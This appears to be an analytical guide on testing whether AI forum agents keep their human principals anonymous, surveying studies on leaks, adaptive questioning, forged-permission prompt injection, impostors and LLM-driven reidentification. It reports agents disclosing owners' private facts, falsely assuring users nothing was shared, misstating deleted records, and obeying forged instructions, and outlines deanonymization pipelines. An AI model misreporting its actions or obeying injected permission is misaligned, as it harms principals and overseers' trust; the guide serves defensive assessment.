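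In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran a broader detector, which also looks for names, on 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. It masked personal data in 0.47% of the text fields, far below the 14.0% of posts that Claude Haiku flagged. The figures are not directly comparable, since one includes comments and the definitions differ. But much of the gap probably arises because facts such as "my human works nights at the hospital" lack the recognisable format of an email address. A filter that checks outgoing posts for such formats could stop an email address or a password, but it would let through most of the facts in the table above.

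Some agents revealed their owner through their account name, before posting anything. Luo and colleagues found that 6.8% of agents had names that referred directly to the owner's Twitter handle, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 10.8%. This did no extra harm on Moltbook, because the handle was already public. On another forum, such a name could be enough to identify the principal, so the assessor should check who chose it and what it is based on.

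The software around the model can also add facts that the principal never told the agent. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, noticed this while testing whether models could recognise who had written a text. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, quoted the account owner's email address when the owner had written the text. The researchers ran nearly all of their experiments through a direct programming interface to keep account details out of the context.

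Desai and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhong and colleagues that studies the same phenomenon. They mention their own case only in passing and give no rate, but it shows that auditing the memory files is not enough. The assessor should also capture the complete text that the software sends to the model and search it for the principal's name, email address and account names.

### What the Moltbook figures leave open

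The failure rate of an agent told to keep its principal anonymous could be higher or lower than 34.6%. Such an agent would presumably disclose less than the agents in the study, whose owners were already publicly linked to them. But the study covers less than a week, and an agent that posts for a year has far more opportunities to disclose something.

The researchers also did not establish that the disclosed facts were true. A language model can invent a struggling owner because that makes a better story. In three cases, agents wrote about matters such as lawsuits, chronic pain or mental health treatment that did not appear in their owners' few tweets. The researchers acknowledge that these could be serious leaks or fiction.

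They also tried to show with a classifier that the disclosures were unintended, but its ratings deserve little weight. It rated 47.4% of the disclosing posts as negative or mocking towards the owner, and owners are unlikely to have approved such posts. But it rated only 1.2% as neutral, which is implausibly low for posts that mostly mention a job or a city.

Some owners may have written the posts themselves or told the agent what to write. When 2,142 agents whose irregular timing suggested human involvement are excluded, the share that disclosed something falls only to 31.8%, so people posting by hand probably don't explain most of the result. But timing can't reveal an owner who dictated a post for the agent to publish on schedule. Brach and colleagues cite evidence that activity on Moltbook peaked during American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered it.

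The study counted statements about owners whose accounts were already known. It did not test how many of those statements would have let a stranger identify the owner.

### Measuring disclosure over a long run

An assessor can avoid several of these problems by testing the agent in a private copy of the forum, with an invented principal. The invented files should match the real ones in length and in the kinds of facts they contain, and the model, software and instructions should be the same ones the principal will use. Because the assessor planted the facts, any that appear in a post are certainly disclosures and not details the agent made up. The test also keeps the real principal's details away from the scoring model.

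The agent should then post on its normal schedule about its normal subjects, and nobody should ask about its principal. The threads should include introductions and discussions where other agents tell stories about their owners, because these make a personal remark seem natural. Between posts, the agent should do ordinary private work, such as drafting emails and booking appointments, so that the test can catch private material that reaches public posts through the same session or memory.

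A short run without disclosures is weak evidence that an agent won't disclose anything later. If *n* independent posts contain no disclosure, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 such posts, the rate is probably below 1% per post, but at a rate of 1% the agent would still have an 87% chance of disclosing something within 200 posts.

Posts by the same agent aren't independent either, since an agent that has mentioned the dog once may keep a note of it. It is better to start several copies from identical files and count each copy as one trial. If 20 copies each write 200 posts and none discloses anything, the chance of a disclosure in a 200-post run is probably below 14%. The assessor should report the result as that limit, which is modest assurance for 4,000 posts.

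The judge model should receive the full list of planted facts and flag hints and partial statements as well as explicit ones. Luo and colleagues' judge had no such list. When unsure, the judge should flag the post, because people can discard false alarms but won't see most of the posts it passes. In the Moltbook data, including medium-confidence flags would have raised the share of disclosures caught from about two thirds to over 90%. People should read every flagged post and a random sample of the rest. The assessor should record which post contained the first disclosure, how many copies disclosed something, and which facts each copy had revealed by the end.

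The test has to cover actions as well as words. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that browse websites for a user and found that the pages they opened could reveal private facts. In one case, Claude opened a guide for Premium subscribers and then told the user that it had not shared the plan's name with the website, although the site's access log had recorded the request. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent ended by stating that it had disclosed nothing personal, and all six models tested did this. The assessor should therefore check posts, links, code credits and access logs directly, and give no weight to the agent's assurance.

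After the invented principal's agent passes testing, the real agent should run for a while with publishing blocked so that the principal can read its drafts. She may recognise clues to her identity that no tester would have thought to plant, such as a favourite anecdote.

An agent that passes the test may also fail it later, because Moltbook agents regularly fetch a checklist from the forum's server and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 48% when the forum redesigned that checklist around 1 March. Another redesign could encourage agents to tell stories about their owners, changing an agent's behaviour even though its principal had changed no settings. The assessor should save the checklist used in the test and repeat the test when the checklist changes.

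## Whether instructions to withhold survive questioning

An agent that reveals nothing about its principal in ordinary posts may still reveal something when asked. To prevent this, many principals will rely on an instruction such as "Never reveal who you work for." That instruction is in the same context as the secret it protects. It also competes with the model's training, which favours helpful answers, and with any reasons the prober gives for wanting an answer.

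Even a model that follows an instruction to withhold a secret can leak it, because the secret influences what the model writes about. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret word. It was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, compared with 50% for random guessing. No story contained the secret word, but when it was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The second copy of Opus did equally well when the first was not told to hide the word.

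A stricter order, to avoid every theme connected with the word, made most models overcorrect. Opus hid "patience" by writing about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. The reader now picked the right story only 25% of the time, so a prober who knew of this habit could reverse the answers and be right 75% of the time. But when readers had to name the word without any candidates, they named 45 of 210 words across seven models under the ordinary instruction and only 2 of 210 under the strict one. A strict order therefore protects a principal better from someone who has no idea who she is than from an employer with a short list.

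Whether a model leaks also depends on the kind of writing. Only Llama 4 of the five main models leaked when writing structured essays. An agent arguing about hospital staffing is doing something closer to those essays, unless it tells anecdotes, which are closer to the stories.

### A simulated forum where other agents share

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) tested how well agents follow an instruction when other agents are talking freely about their owners. They built a Moltbook-style forum with 2,533 agents, each with an invented owner and about 97 private facts. The agents ran on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano and wrote 111,209 posts and replies over 25 simulated days. A judge model compared each post or reply with its author's profile and flagged about 2,500, or 2.2%.

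The leak rate was under 2% in communities about memory and agent tools, but over 16% in the one for introductions. The most common leaks concerned general identity (1,496 items) and employment (921), the details that most threaten a principal's anonymity.

In a second experiment, the researchers froze the forum and put one agent at a time into it. They tested five OpenAI models and two Gemini 3 previews, with 1,000 runs per model and 7,000 in total. They used ten new profiles, and each run lasted between 10 and 50 actions. The experiment had five levels. The forum was unchanged at the lowest, and at the others the researchers planted posts in which invented agents casually shared details about their owners. These posts had enough upvotes to put them at the top, and they spread from one community to all 124 as the level rose. Half of the runs included an instruction not to disclose private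 information.

The paper gives exact counts of leaking posts and replies for three of the models. The last column shows these counts divided by the 500 runs each model had with the instruction.

| Model | Leaks without instruction | Leaks with instruction | Reduction | Leaks per run with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,624 | 2,102 | 20% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,889 | 2,194 | 24% | 4.4 |
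| GPT-5 | 2,296 | 482 | 79% | 1.0 |

According to the study's website, *Got a Secret?* (2026), only GPT-5 had a large reduction in leaks, and all the other models still had thousands. Even GPT-5 leaked about once per run of at most 50 actions. In an extreme case, an agent in a forum with planted posts disclosed private facts in 27 of the 29 items it wrote.

The study's headline percentages are less reliable than these counts. Priyanshu and colleagues report that violations across OpenAI's models rose from 19.95% in single-turn tests to 45.3% in their social setting. But 19.95% is exactly the average of GPT-4o's and GPT-5's violation scores on CIMemories, which are shares of facts, while the new study's judge flags posts and replies. The two percentages measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that a social setting doubles the rate. The researchers also don't explain why OpenAI's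 models leaked at a rate of 45.3% in the controlled runs when models from the same company leaked in about 2% of items during the 25-day simulation.

With the instruction, leakage stayed above 37.8% according to the paper, and above 37.8% "for most models" according to the website. The website is probably right, because the rates for the ten profiles, averaged over all seven models, ranged from 27.8% to 36.4%, so some models must have leaked less than 37.8%. The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound because the judge only approximates what counts as an inappropriate disclosure.

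In the paper's 25-day simulation, replies were 8 times as likely to leak if the previous reply in the thread had leaked (12.8% compared with 1.6%). The paper also gives a figure of 5.1 for this contagion between agents, but only once, in the introduction, and without supporting data. That number may be left over from an earlier draft, and 8 is the figure to quote.

Neither figure shows that one agent's disclosure causes the next. Some threads invite personal details, and in those threads a reply and the one after it are both more likely to leak. Suppose 10% of replies are in threads where 15% of replies leak, and the rest are in threads where 0.3% do. Even if no agent influences any other, a reply leaks 12.8% of the time after a leaking reply and 1.6% of the time after a clean one, which are the published figures. The controlled runs could separate the effect of earlier disclosures from the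 effect of the thread, because only the planted posts differ between levels, but the paper doesn't break its results down by level. Either way, the principal has a reason to keep the agent out of introduction threads.

### Questioners who adapt

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), also known as *Beyond Jailbreaking*, had one model question another for up to 100 turns to extract a particular fact. In one scenario, the agent represented a hospital and had to help an insurer verify a claim. In the other, it scheduled job interviews from its user's calendar. The agent had a full profile of the person, with labels stating which facts it must not disclose. The questioning model planned its approach and adjusted it after each answer, while an auditing model that had been given the secret checked whether it was disclosed.

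The best questioner obtained the patient's family medical history in 75% of conversations. An older method that sent unconnected questions succeeded in 15%, even though it also had 100 attempts. The difference therefore came from adapting to the answers rather than from asking more often. In the scheduling scenario, the adaptive questioners obtained information about confidential meetings or other job interviews in 35% to 55% of conversations. The older methods obtained nothing, so an assessor who had used only those methods would have passed the agent.

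More capable questioners also succeeded more often. Against the same agent, one type of questioner succeeded in 55% of conversations when it ran on an 8-billion-parameter model and in 90% when it ran on a 70-billion-parameter model. Questioners that followed a long plan were most likely to succeed after 10 to 20 exchanges, while those that only reacted to the last answer did best early on.

The agent could reveal a fact without stating it. In one conversation it mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. But the questioner also attributed a mental health condition to every patient who didn't have one, often after a general discussion of common conditions. A prober trying to identify a hidden principal could make the same kind of mistake.

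These percentages come from only 20 people per scenario, so the true rate behind the 75% could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. The agent also ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, which is now old. Its job was harder than a forum agent's, because it had to discuss the patient's health to do its task, while a forum agent can refuse every question about its principal and carry on with the argument.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, describe how more recent agents failed with people. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts and a chat server. Nobody had told these agents to hide their owners, and the study reports individual cases rather than failure rates. Several of them bear directly on a hidden principal:

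- One agent, asked to arrange a meeting with its owner, became suspicious and refused, but gave out the owner's private email address along the way.
- Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, it handed over the number, bank details and medical information.
- A third kept the content of a secret but revealed that the secret existed, and later wrote a public post about the episode.

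In the first two cases, the agent recognised the sensitive request but missed the disclosure next to it. An instruction that mentions only the principal's name could lead to the same mistake, since an agent might refuse to give the name and still forward an email with it in the signature.

Guilt also worked on an agent that had named a researcher in a public post. The researcher complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate. The agent first offered to remove the name, then deleted entries from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It refused to show its memory file but offered a record of what it had just deleted. The pressure ended when the owner told the agent to stay. An owner who wants to remain hidden can't intervene so openly.

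A prober may also pose as the principal. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent was already suspicious, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of that suspicion and accepted the impostor. Two other agents received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. They rejected the claim, then asked the owner on the chat server, and he confirmed that he was still their creator. On a public forum, that exchange would have identified him.

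The agents resisted cruder attempts. One detected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands. Resistance to well-known tricks is therefore poor evidence that an agent will handle an ordinary-sounding request.

### Invented reasons to disclose

The impostor succeeded by inventing a situation in which obeying would have been right. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email or on a web page, that gets an agent to act against its principal's wishes. Many defences look for commands hidden in such text, but an attacker can instead describe a situation in which the forbidden action looks proper, for example by claiming that the principal has already agreed to it.

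The formal version compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the claim is true and acting on it is appropriate. In the other, an attacker made it up. If the agent can't verify the claim, it has to act on it with the same probability *p* in both situations. It will then obey a share *p* of the false claims and wrongly reject a share 1 − *p* of the true ones, so reducing one error increases the other. In some cases, the agent can tell the two situations apart by checking with the principal or verifying the sender's identity. The researchers acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment.

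The experiment used an email assistant whose user had authorised it only to read and summarise. An attacking model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply anyway, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The test measured only whether the assistant sent unauthorised emails, but a forged message from the principal could also be used to make an agent disclose names.

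For the principal's name, the trade-off is much smaller than the argument suggests. She never needs the agent to tell her who she is, so it can treat every request for her name as illegitimate and lose almost nothing. Facts the agent may share under some conditions are harder to protect. Under the nurse's rule, the agent may mention that she works nights when this is necessary to the argument, and a skilled prober can construct an argument that makes it seem necessary. The limit on the running total of disclosures matters more than the agent's judgement of what is necessary, because a prober's story doesn't change the total.

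Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that explicit boundaries help. In a test without an attacker, a colleague's message combined a request the user had authorised with one she had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the instructions stated that outside communication needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. An explicit order such as "Never state or confirm her city, to anyone, including someone who claims to be her" is therefore better than "Be discreet."

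### Eight cities

An agent can obey an order not to state or confirm its principal's city and still reveal the city through its refusals. Suppose a prober suspects that the principal lives in one of eight cities and asks about each in turn. If the agent truthfully denies seven and declines to comment on the other, the prober learns the city. If all eight were equally likely at the start, the answers supply 3 bits of information, as much as naming the city would have.

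Bayes' theorem shows what it would take to give nothing away:

P(city | answers) ∝ P(city) × P(answers | city)

After the conversation, how strongly the prober believes that the principal lives in a given city depends on the prober's earlier belief and on how likely the agent was to give these answers if the principal lived there. The prober learns nothing from the answers only if that likelihood is the same for every city. An agent that declines all eight questions in the same way meets this condition. If the agent instead denies the wrong cities and declines to answer about the right one, the prober can identify the city, because the agent would give those answers only if its principal lived there.

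An agent might decline to answer some false guesses to hide the true one. Suppose it always declines the true city and declines each false one half the time. After one round, three or four false cities remain on average, so the prober has eliminated about half of the list. If the prober returns under new names and the agent chooses afresh each time, each false city has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five rounds, so there is an 80% chance that only the true city is left. The agent could keep a record and always decline the same cities, but the prober would still have eliminated the others.

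The refusals must also sound alike. An agent that answers "I don't discuss that" to seven cities and "Why do you want to know?" to the eighth still reveals which city is different. A fixed sentence is the safest reply. Holtzman and West found a similar effect with short jokes, which leaked nothing because the models told one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret word was. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

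Uniform refusal only works if the agent refuses every question on a subject, starting with the first. The agent can confirm that its principal is a nurse, because that is already public. But if it won't say which ward she works on, it must also refuse to rule out wards where she obviously doesn't work. It must also refuse to confirm or deny guesses about conditional facts. The agent may volunteer that she works nights, but if it confirms true guesses and declines to answer false ones, the prober can infer from each refusal that the guess was wrong.

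Giving the same refusal to every question about the principal makes conversation awkward. Someone recommending a local support group will ask where the principal lives, and the agent has to answer as stiffly as it would a hostile journalist. It can't dismiss an absurd guess or clear an innocent person whom the forum has wrongly identified as the principal, because its silence about the next suspect would then suggest that the guess was right. The principal can reduce some of the awkwardness with a notice on the agent's profile stating that it is an AI, acts for someone who wishes to remain anonymous, and answers no questions about them. People who have read the notice already know that the agent is keeping a secret, so a refusal doesn't reveal that there is one.

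### Refusing without lying

The agent could more simply deny all eight cities, including the right one, but that would be a lie, and some models are trained not to lie. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even white lies. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

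Claude may decline to share information and need not give its reasons, as long as it is open about declining. It can therefore say "I won't discuss who I work for", but not "I don't know who I work for" if the name is in the context. It must also be honest with people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, so the same duty covers strangers on a forum.

The constitution allows operators to give Claude a persona, and an invented username should be fine. An invented life story is harder to defend if readers will take it as true. By default, Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, even when using a persona. The nurse's agent therefore shouldn't write "I worked a double shift last night." It has to refer to the nurse it works for, which draws attention to her and prompts questions.

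An agent that won't lie can still protect its principal's name by refusing every question about it, because a refusal contains no false statement. But it has to start refusing before the first guess. If it has truthfully denied seven cities and the eighth is correct, "yes" confirms the city, "no" is a lie, and declining to answer also gives it away.

Lying is also of limited use, because a false answer has to agree with everything else the account has published. The agent under pressure in *Agents of Chaos* told the researcher that the record of their name was gone. It had removed the name from its files, but the conversation containing the name was still in its context. A second researcher noticed the contradiction, which made the agent look dishonest and gave the first researcher more leverage.

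OpenAI's models follow a document called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Instructions can't override a small set of hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. For instance, a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Whether a principal could order such a model to lie for her therefore depends on the level of its honesty rules, which the assessor should look up in the version in force. This doesn't matter if the model uniformly refuses to answer, since it then has no need to lie.

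Such documents describe the companies' aims, and the model may behave differently. Under the constitution, Claude should be wary of unverified messages that claim special authority, but less wary when the sender asks for more caution. This is right for a hidden principal, since a forged request for more secrecy does her little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nevertheless accepted forged permission in most of the email scenarios.

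### A fair questioning test

The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were in use by May 2026, and their developers have since released successors. Newer models may keep secrets better, but newer questioners are also more capable, and in the hospital scenario a stronger questioner made a large difference. The assessor therefore has to question the model the principal will use, and can reuse the invented principal and private forum from the test for unprompted disclosure.

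The questioner should be a strong model or a skilled person who doesn't know the answers, reads each reply and adapts. Five turns are too few to show much. Thirty turns would cover the period in which most successful attacks on the hospital agent happened, and a few conversations should run to a hundred. Some questions should be indirect, such as requests to summarise or forward text that contains the secret. Others should offer lists of guesses, and some lists should omit the true answer, to check that the agent refuses those the same way.

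Several questioners should share their notes, since a real prober can use many accounts. They should try again in new sessions and through other channels, because the agent may lose its suspicion in either case. At least one should claim to be the principal. The questioning should begin with a newly installed agent and continue after weeks of ordinary use. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests outside its authority when it had no history with the sender, and 7.0% after a run of legitimate requests.

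Two control runs help the assessor interpret the results. In the first, the assessor removes the order to withhold and changes nothing else. If the agent leaks equally often, the order has no effect, as with Opus and the secret words. In the second, the assessor removes the secret facts from the agent's files. Any correct guesses the questioners still make must come from luck or general knowledge, so a result with the facts in place is evidence of a leak only if the questioners guess correctly more often than they did without them.

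The assessor can easily score explicit disclosures against the list of planted facts. To catch leaks through refusals, the assessor can set up pairs of agents that are identical except for one fact, such as the principal's city, and ask both the same questions. A reader gets the two transcripts and tries to tell which agent has which city. With 100 pairs, between 40 and 60 right answers is consistent with guessing. A score well below 40 is as bad as one well above 60, because a prober could reverse the answers.

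The assessor should also include friendly questioners who only want to discuss hospital staffing. An agent that refuses all their questions keeps its principal anonymous but is of little use to that principal.

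## Linking scattered facts to a name

Suppose that for a year an agent publishes only permitted facts about its principal and refuses every question about her name. A prober can still collect those facts and look for a person who fits them all. Researchers call this reidentification, which means connecting anonymous or pseudonymous material to a named person or organisation.

### From film ratings to forum posts

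In the classic case, Netflix released its customers' film ratings without their names for a public contest. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of those records to public profiles on IMDb, where people also rate films, and needed only a handful of films to do it. According to Lermen and colleagues, a film counted towards a match if both records had a similar rating for it from about the same date, and films that few people had rated counted for more. If a film with *n* ratings has a weight of 1/log *n*, one with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000.

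The method needs structured data. Netflix and IMDb both stored a title, a score and a date for each rating, so a program could compare the records directly. A forum post such as "We were two short on the ward again last night" has no such fields. Someone first has to work out that the writer is probably a nurse who works nights, and nobody would spend the hours needed to identify most people this way.

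Lermen and colleagues had language models do that work in four stages. First, a model reads an account's posts and summarizes the details that might distinguish the writer, such as a profession, a town or an unusual hobby. Next, a program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates with the closest embeddings. This search takes little compute even with tens of thousands of candidates, but the right person often ranks tenth or fiftieth. A stronger model therefore reads the shortlist and chooses the likeliest candidate, or none. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in each match, and the prober sets a threshold below which it makes no guess. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but misses more of the right ones.

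To measure this, the researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They built three sets:

- 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000.
- 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the main film community and in smaller ones. The system saw only their film reviews and had to match the two halves.
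- 5,000 Reddit users whose comments the researchers split into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them. The system had to find the later half among 10,000.

| Test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 55% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film reviews | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, earlier and later halves | about two thirds | about one third | near 0% |

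The study's headline figure, a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, fits the last test, for which The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* also gives about two thirds. The 45.1% in the first row is less certain than it looks, because the paper's analysis of pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same precision and number of candidates.

In the film test, the older method also received tables of titles, ratings and dates that a language model had extracted from the reviews, but it still identified almost nobody. The newer system's advantage therefore comes partly from evaluating the evidence, for example by detecting that two reviews praise the same actor in the same scene.

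### Overlap and pool size

For most of the film fans, the two halves had little in common, and the results depended heavily on the amount of overlap. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, 8.4% of those with two to four, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. An agent can therefore mention its principal's fear of moths every week without helping a prober much, provided that no other source connects the principal with moths.

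The number of candidates had a smaller effect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their measurements:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers recall by about nine percentage points. For an employer with 400 staff, the line gives about 75%. For a million candidates, it gives 45%, and a similar line for the split Reddit accounts gives about 35%, but both million-candidate figures are extrapolated far beyond the pools the researchers tested. Without the reasoning stage, recall fell much faster, from 47.6% at 1,000 candidates to 26.6% at 89,000.

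### Searching the open web

A prober who has no candidate list can give the account's facts to an agent with web search. Lermen and colleagues tried this on four groups of people. The agent gave no answer for nearly all the remaining people in each group.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
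| Career discussions on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

People in the first three groups had revealed their own identities. The researchers then removed the direct identifiers but left in institutions, local businesses and colleagues' names, which narrow the search considerably. The nurse's rule forbids all of these, so her agent's account would look more like those in the third group, where people mostly discussed general software topics without mentioning employers or projects. The system identified only a quarter of that group.

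The scientists are the most realistic group, because nobody had linked them to their words in advance. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, that its Claude model had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Of these, 125 were with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who described published work and used a model with web search to look for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The model returned seven matches with very high confidence, and Li accepted six after reading the full transcripts and publications. Some of the six were theses, which identify a single author, whereas a paper with five authors would only have narrowed the interviewee down to one of five people.

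Lermen and colleagues later claimed to have identified nine scientists from the same interviews. That is 27% of the 33 they tried to identify but 7% of all 125, and they also had to check the matches by hand. Neither result could be checked against confirmed identities, so the precision is an informed judgement.

In several of Li's cases, no single answer identified the project, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough detail to make it recognisable. A forum reader who keeps asking the agent for examples could draw out identifying details in the same way without meaning any harm. Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As of 8 January 2026, it had clarified the description of the data but left the interviews online.

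### One hundred wrong names

In most of these tests, every account had a match among the candidates, which inflates precision. Even a very low error rate produces many wrong names when the pool is large.

Suppose a matcher compares an account with one person at a time and wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 people who aren't the principal. In a pool of a million, it accepts about 100 wrong people. Even if it also always accepts the principal, the prober has about 101 names, each with a 1% chance of being right. With the hospital's list of 600 nurses, the same matcher would produce a wrong name only about 6% of the time.

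To narrow down the 101 names, the prober needs evidence that the matcher hasn't already used. If the matcher selected people because they are nurses with an interest in staffing, finding that they all belong to a nursing union won't help. A dated event is more useful. If the account once mentioned that its principal was stuck overnight at a particular airport, the prober can look for candidates who were travelling that day. Suppose a wrong person passes such a check 1 time in 100. One check leaves about one wrong name beside the right one. A second, independent check leaves 0.01 wrong names on average, so the prober can be about 99% sure. In the terms used for the beekeeping pharmacist, each check supplies 6.6 bits. A firm contradiction can rule out a candidate immediately.

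Lermen and colleagues express the problem as a formula:

precision = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool, and TPR is the recall. FMR is how often the system names the wrong person when the right one is in the pool, and FPIR is how often it names anyone when the right person isn't in the pool. When π is small, the last term dominates.

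The researchers estimate that the system would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is thin, though the result would be alarming if it held. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would name nine of them correctly and make only one wrong identification. The researchers tested 5,000 accounts without a match, so their estimate is possible only if the system named none of them wrongly. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, or 600 wrong names per million accounts, which would reduce precision to about 1.5%. The test was too small to show whether the true precision is closer to 90% or 1.5%.

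### Starting from a suspect

The base rate protects a principal much less once a prober has somebody in mind. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. According to a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), the agent must start with a name and enough detail to tell the person from others who share it. The study is therefore more relevant to confirming a suspected principal than to finding an unknown one.

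The researchers had the agent write dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers, at around $100 per dossier. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered the questionnaire rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate of the time a person would have needed to do the same work was 30 hours. Antipov reports that about 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to find. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, instead reports that about 80% found at least one fact that shocked them.

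The agent inferred some findings that no source stated. It worked out one man's street and house number from his email domain, and it discovered an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships. It also linked some volunteers to anonymous accounts. Someone who commissioned a dossier on a principal for another reason could find the forum account of the principal's agent in the same way.

The researchers also compared the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about the family, relationships, homes and other circumstances of seven volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly, taking about four hours and charging $284 per volunteer on average. The agent matched that score for $16 per volunteer and reached 78% for $70. The sample was small, and Antipov notes that the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would, though they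 could use their paid databases and AI tools.

Such prices also make it practical to find facts that no public list contains, such as whether a nurse has a small child or a sick parent. Investigating all 600 of the hospital's nurses would cost $9,600 at $16 each, though in many countries it would be illegal for an employer to do this.

Dossiers can also implicate the wrong person. Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in theirs. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were impossible to judge. One dossier listed the family cat, which had a Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. A prober who investigates only one suspect will usually find some facts that fit, and can't tell how much they mean without investigating a few other people the same way.

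### Rocher's objection

Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks people could read too much into the February study. Hart reports in *AI tools can unmask anonymous accounts*, an article for The Verge, that Rocher objected that the experiments took place in laboratory conditions, with data the researchers had selected and anonymised for the purpose. Rocher added that the algorithms "remain far from what humans can do". Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, had stayed unidentified for more than a decade, he said, and whistleblowers could still talk to journalists without being exposed.

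Lermen and colleagues concede part of this in their paper. Their tests may overstate recall, because someone who links to their own LinkedIn page probably wasn't trying hard to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for average accounts, because a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them. They add that linking accounts to names is now cheap enough to do on a large scale. Daniel Paleka, who worked on both studies, told Hart that a human investigator could in principle have found everything the model found.

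The argument about wrong guesses is weaker than it sounds. Suppose users are more careful, so the system correctly names only 10% of 338 accounts, or 34 people, but still names 25 wrong people, as it did for Hacker News. Precision would fall from 90% to 58%, although the rate of wrong guesses hadn't changed. Careful principals would be safer than the published figures suggest, and strangers would be in more danger of a false accusation.

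Nakamoto is a poor guide to ordinary risk, though. One pseudonym that survived years of attention shows that a very careful person can stay anonymous, but people hear less about the pseudonyms that failed. Rocher's remark about human ability also predates the December study, in which an agent did as well as professionals at online research. The agent already had the names of the people it researched, so the study doesn't refute Rocher on the harder task of finding an unknown person. The objection is strongest when the agent reveals few checkable facts and nobody yet suspects its principal.

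### When an agent does the writing

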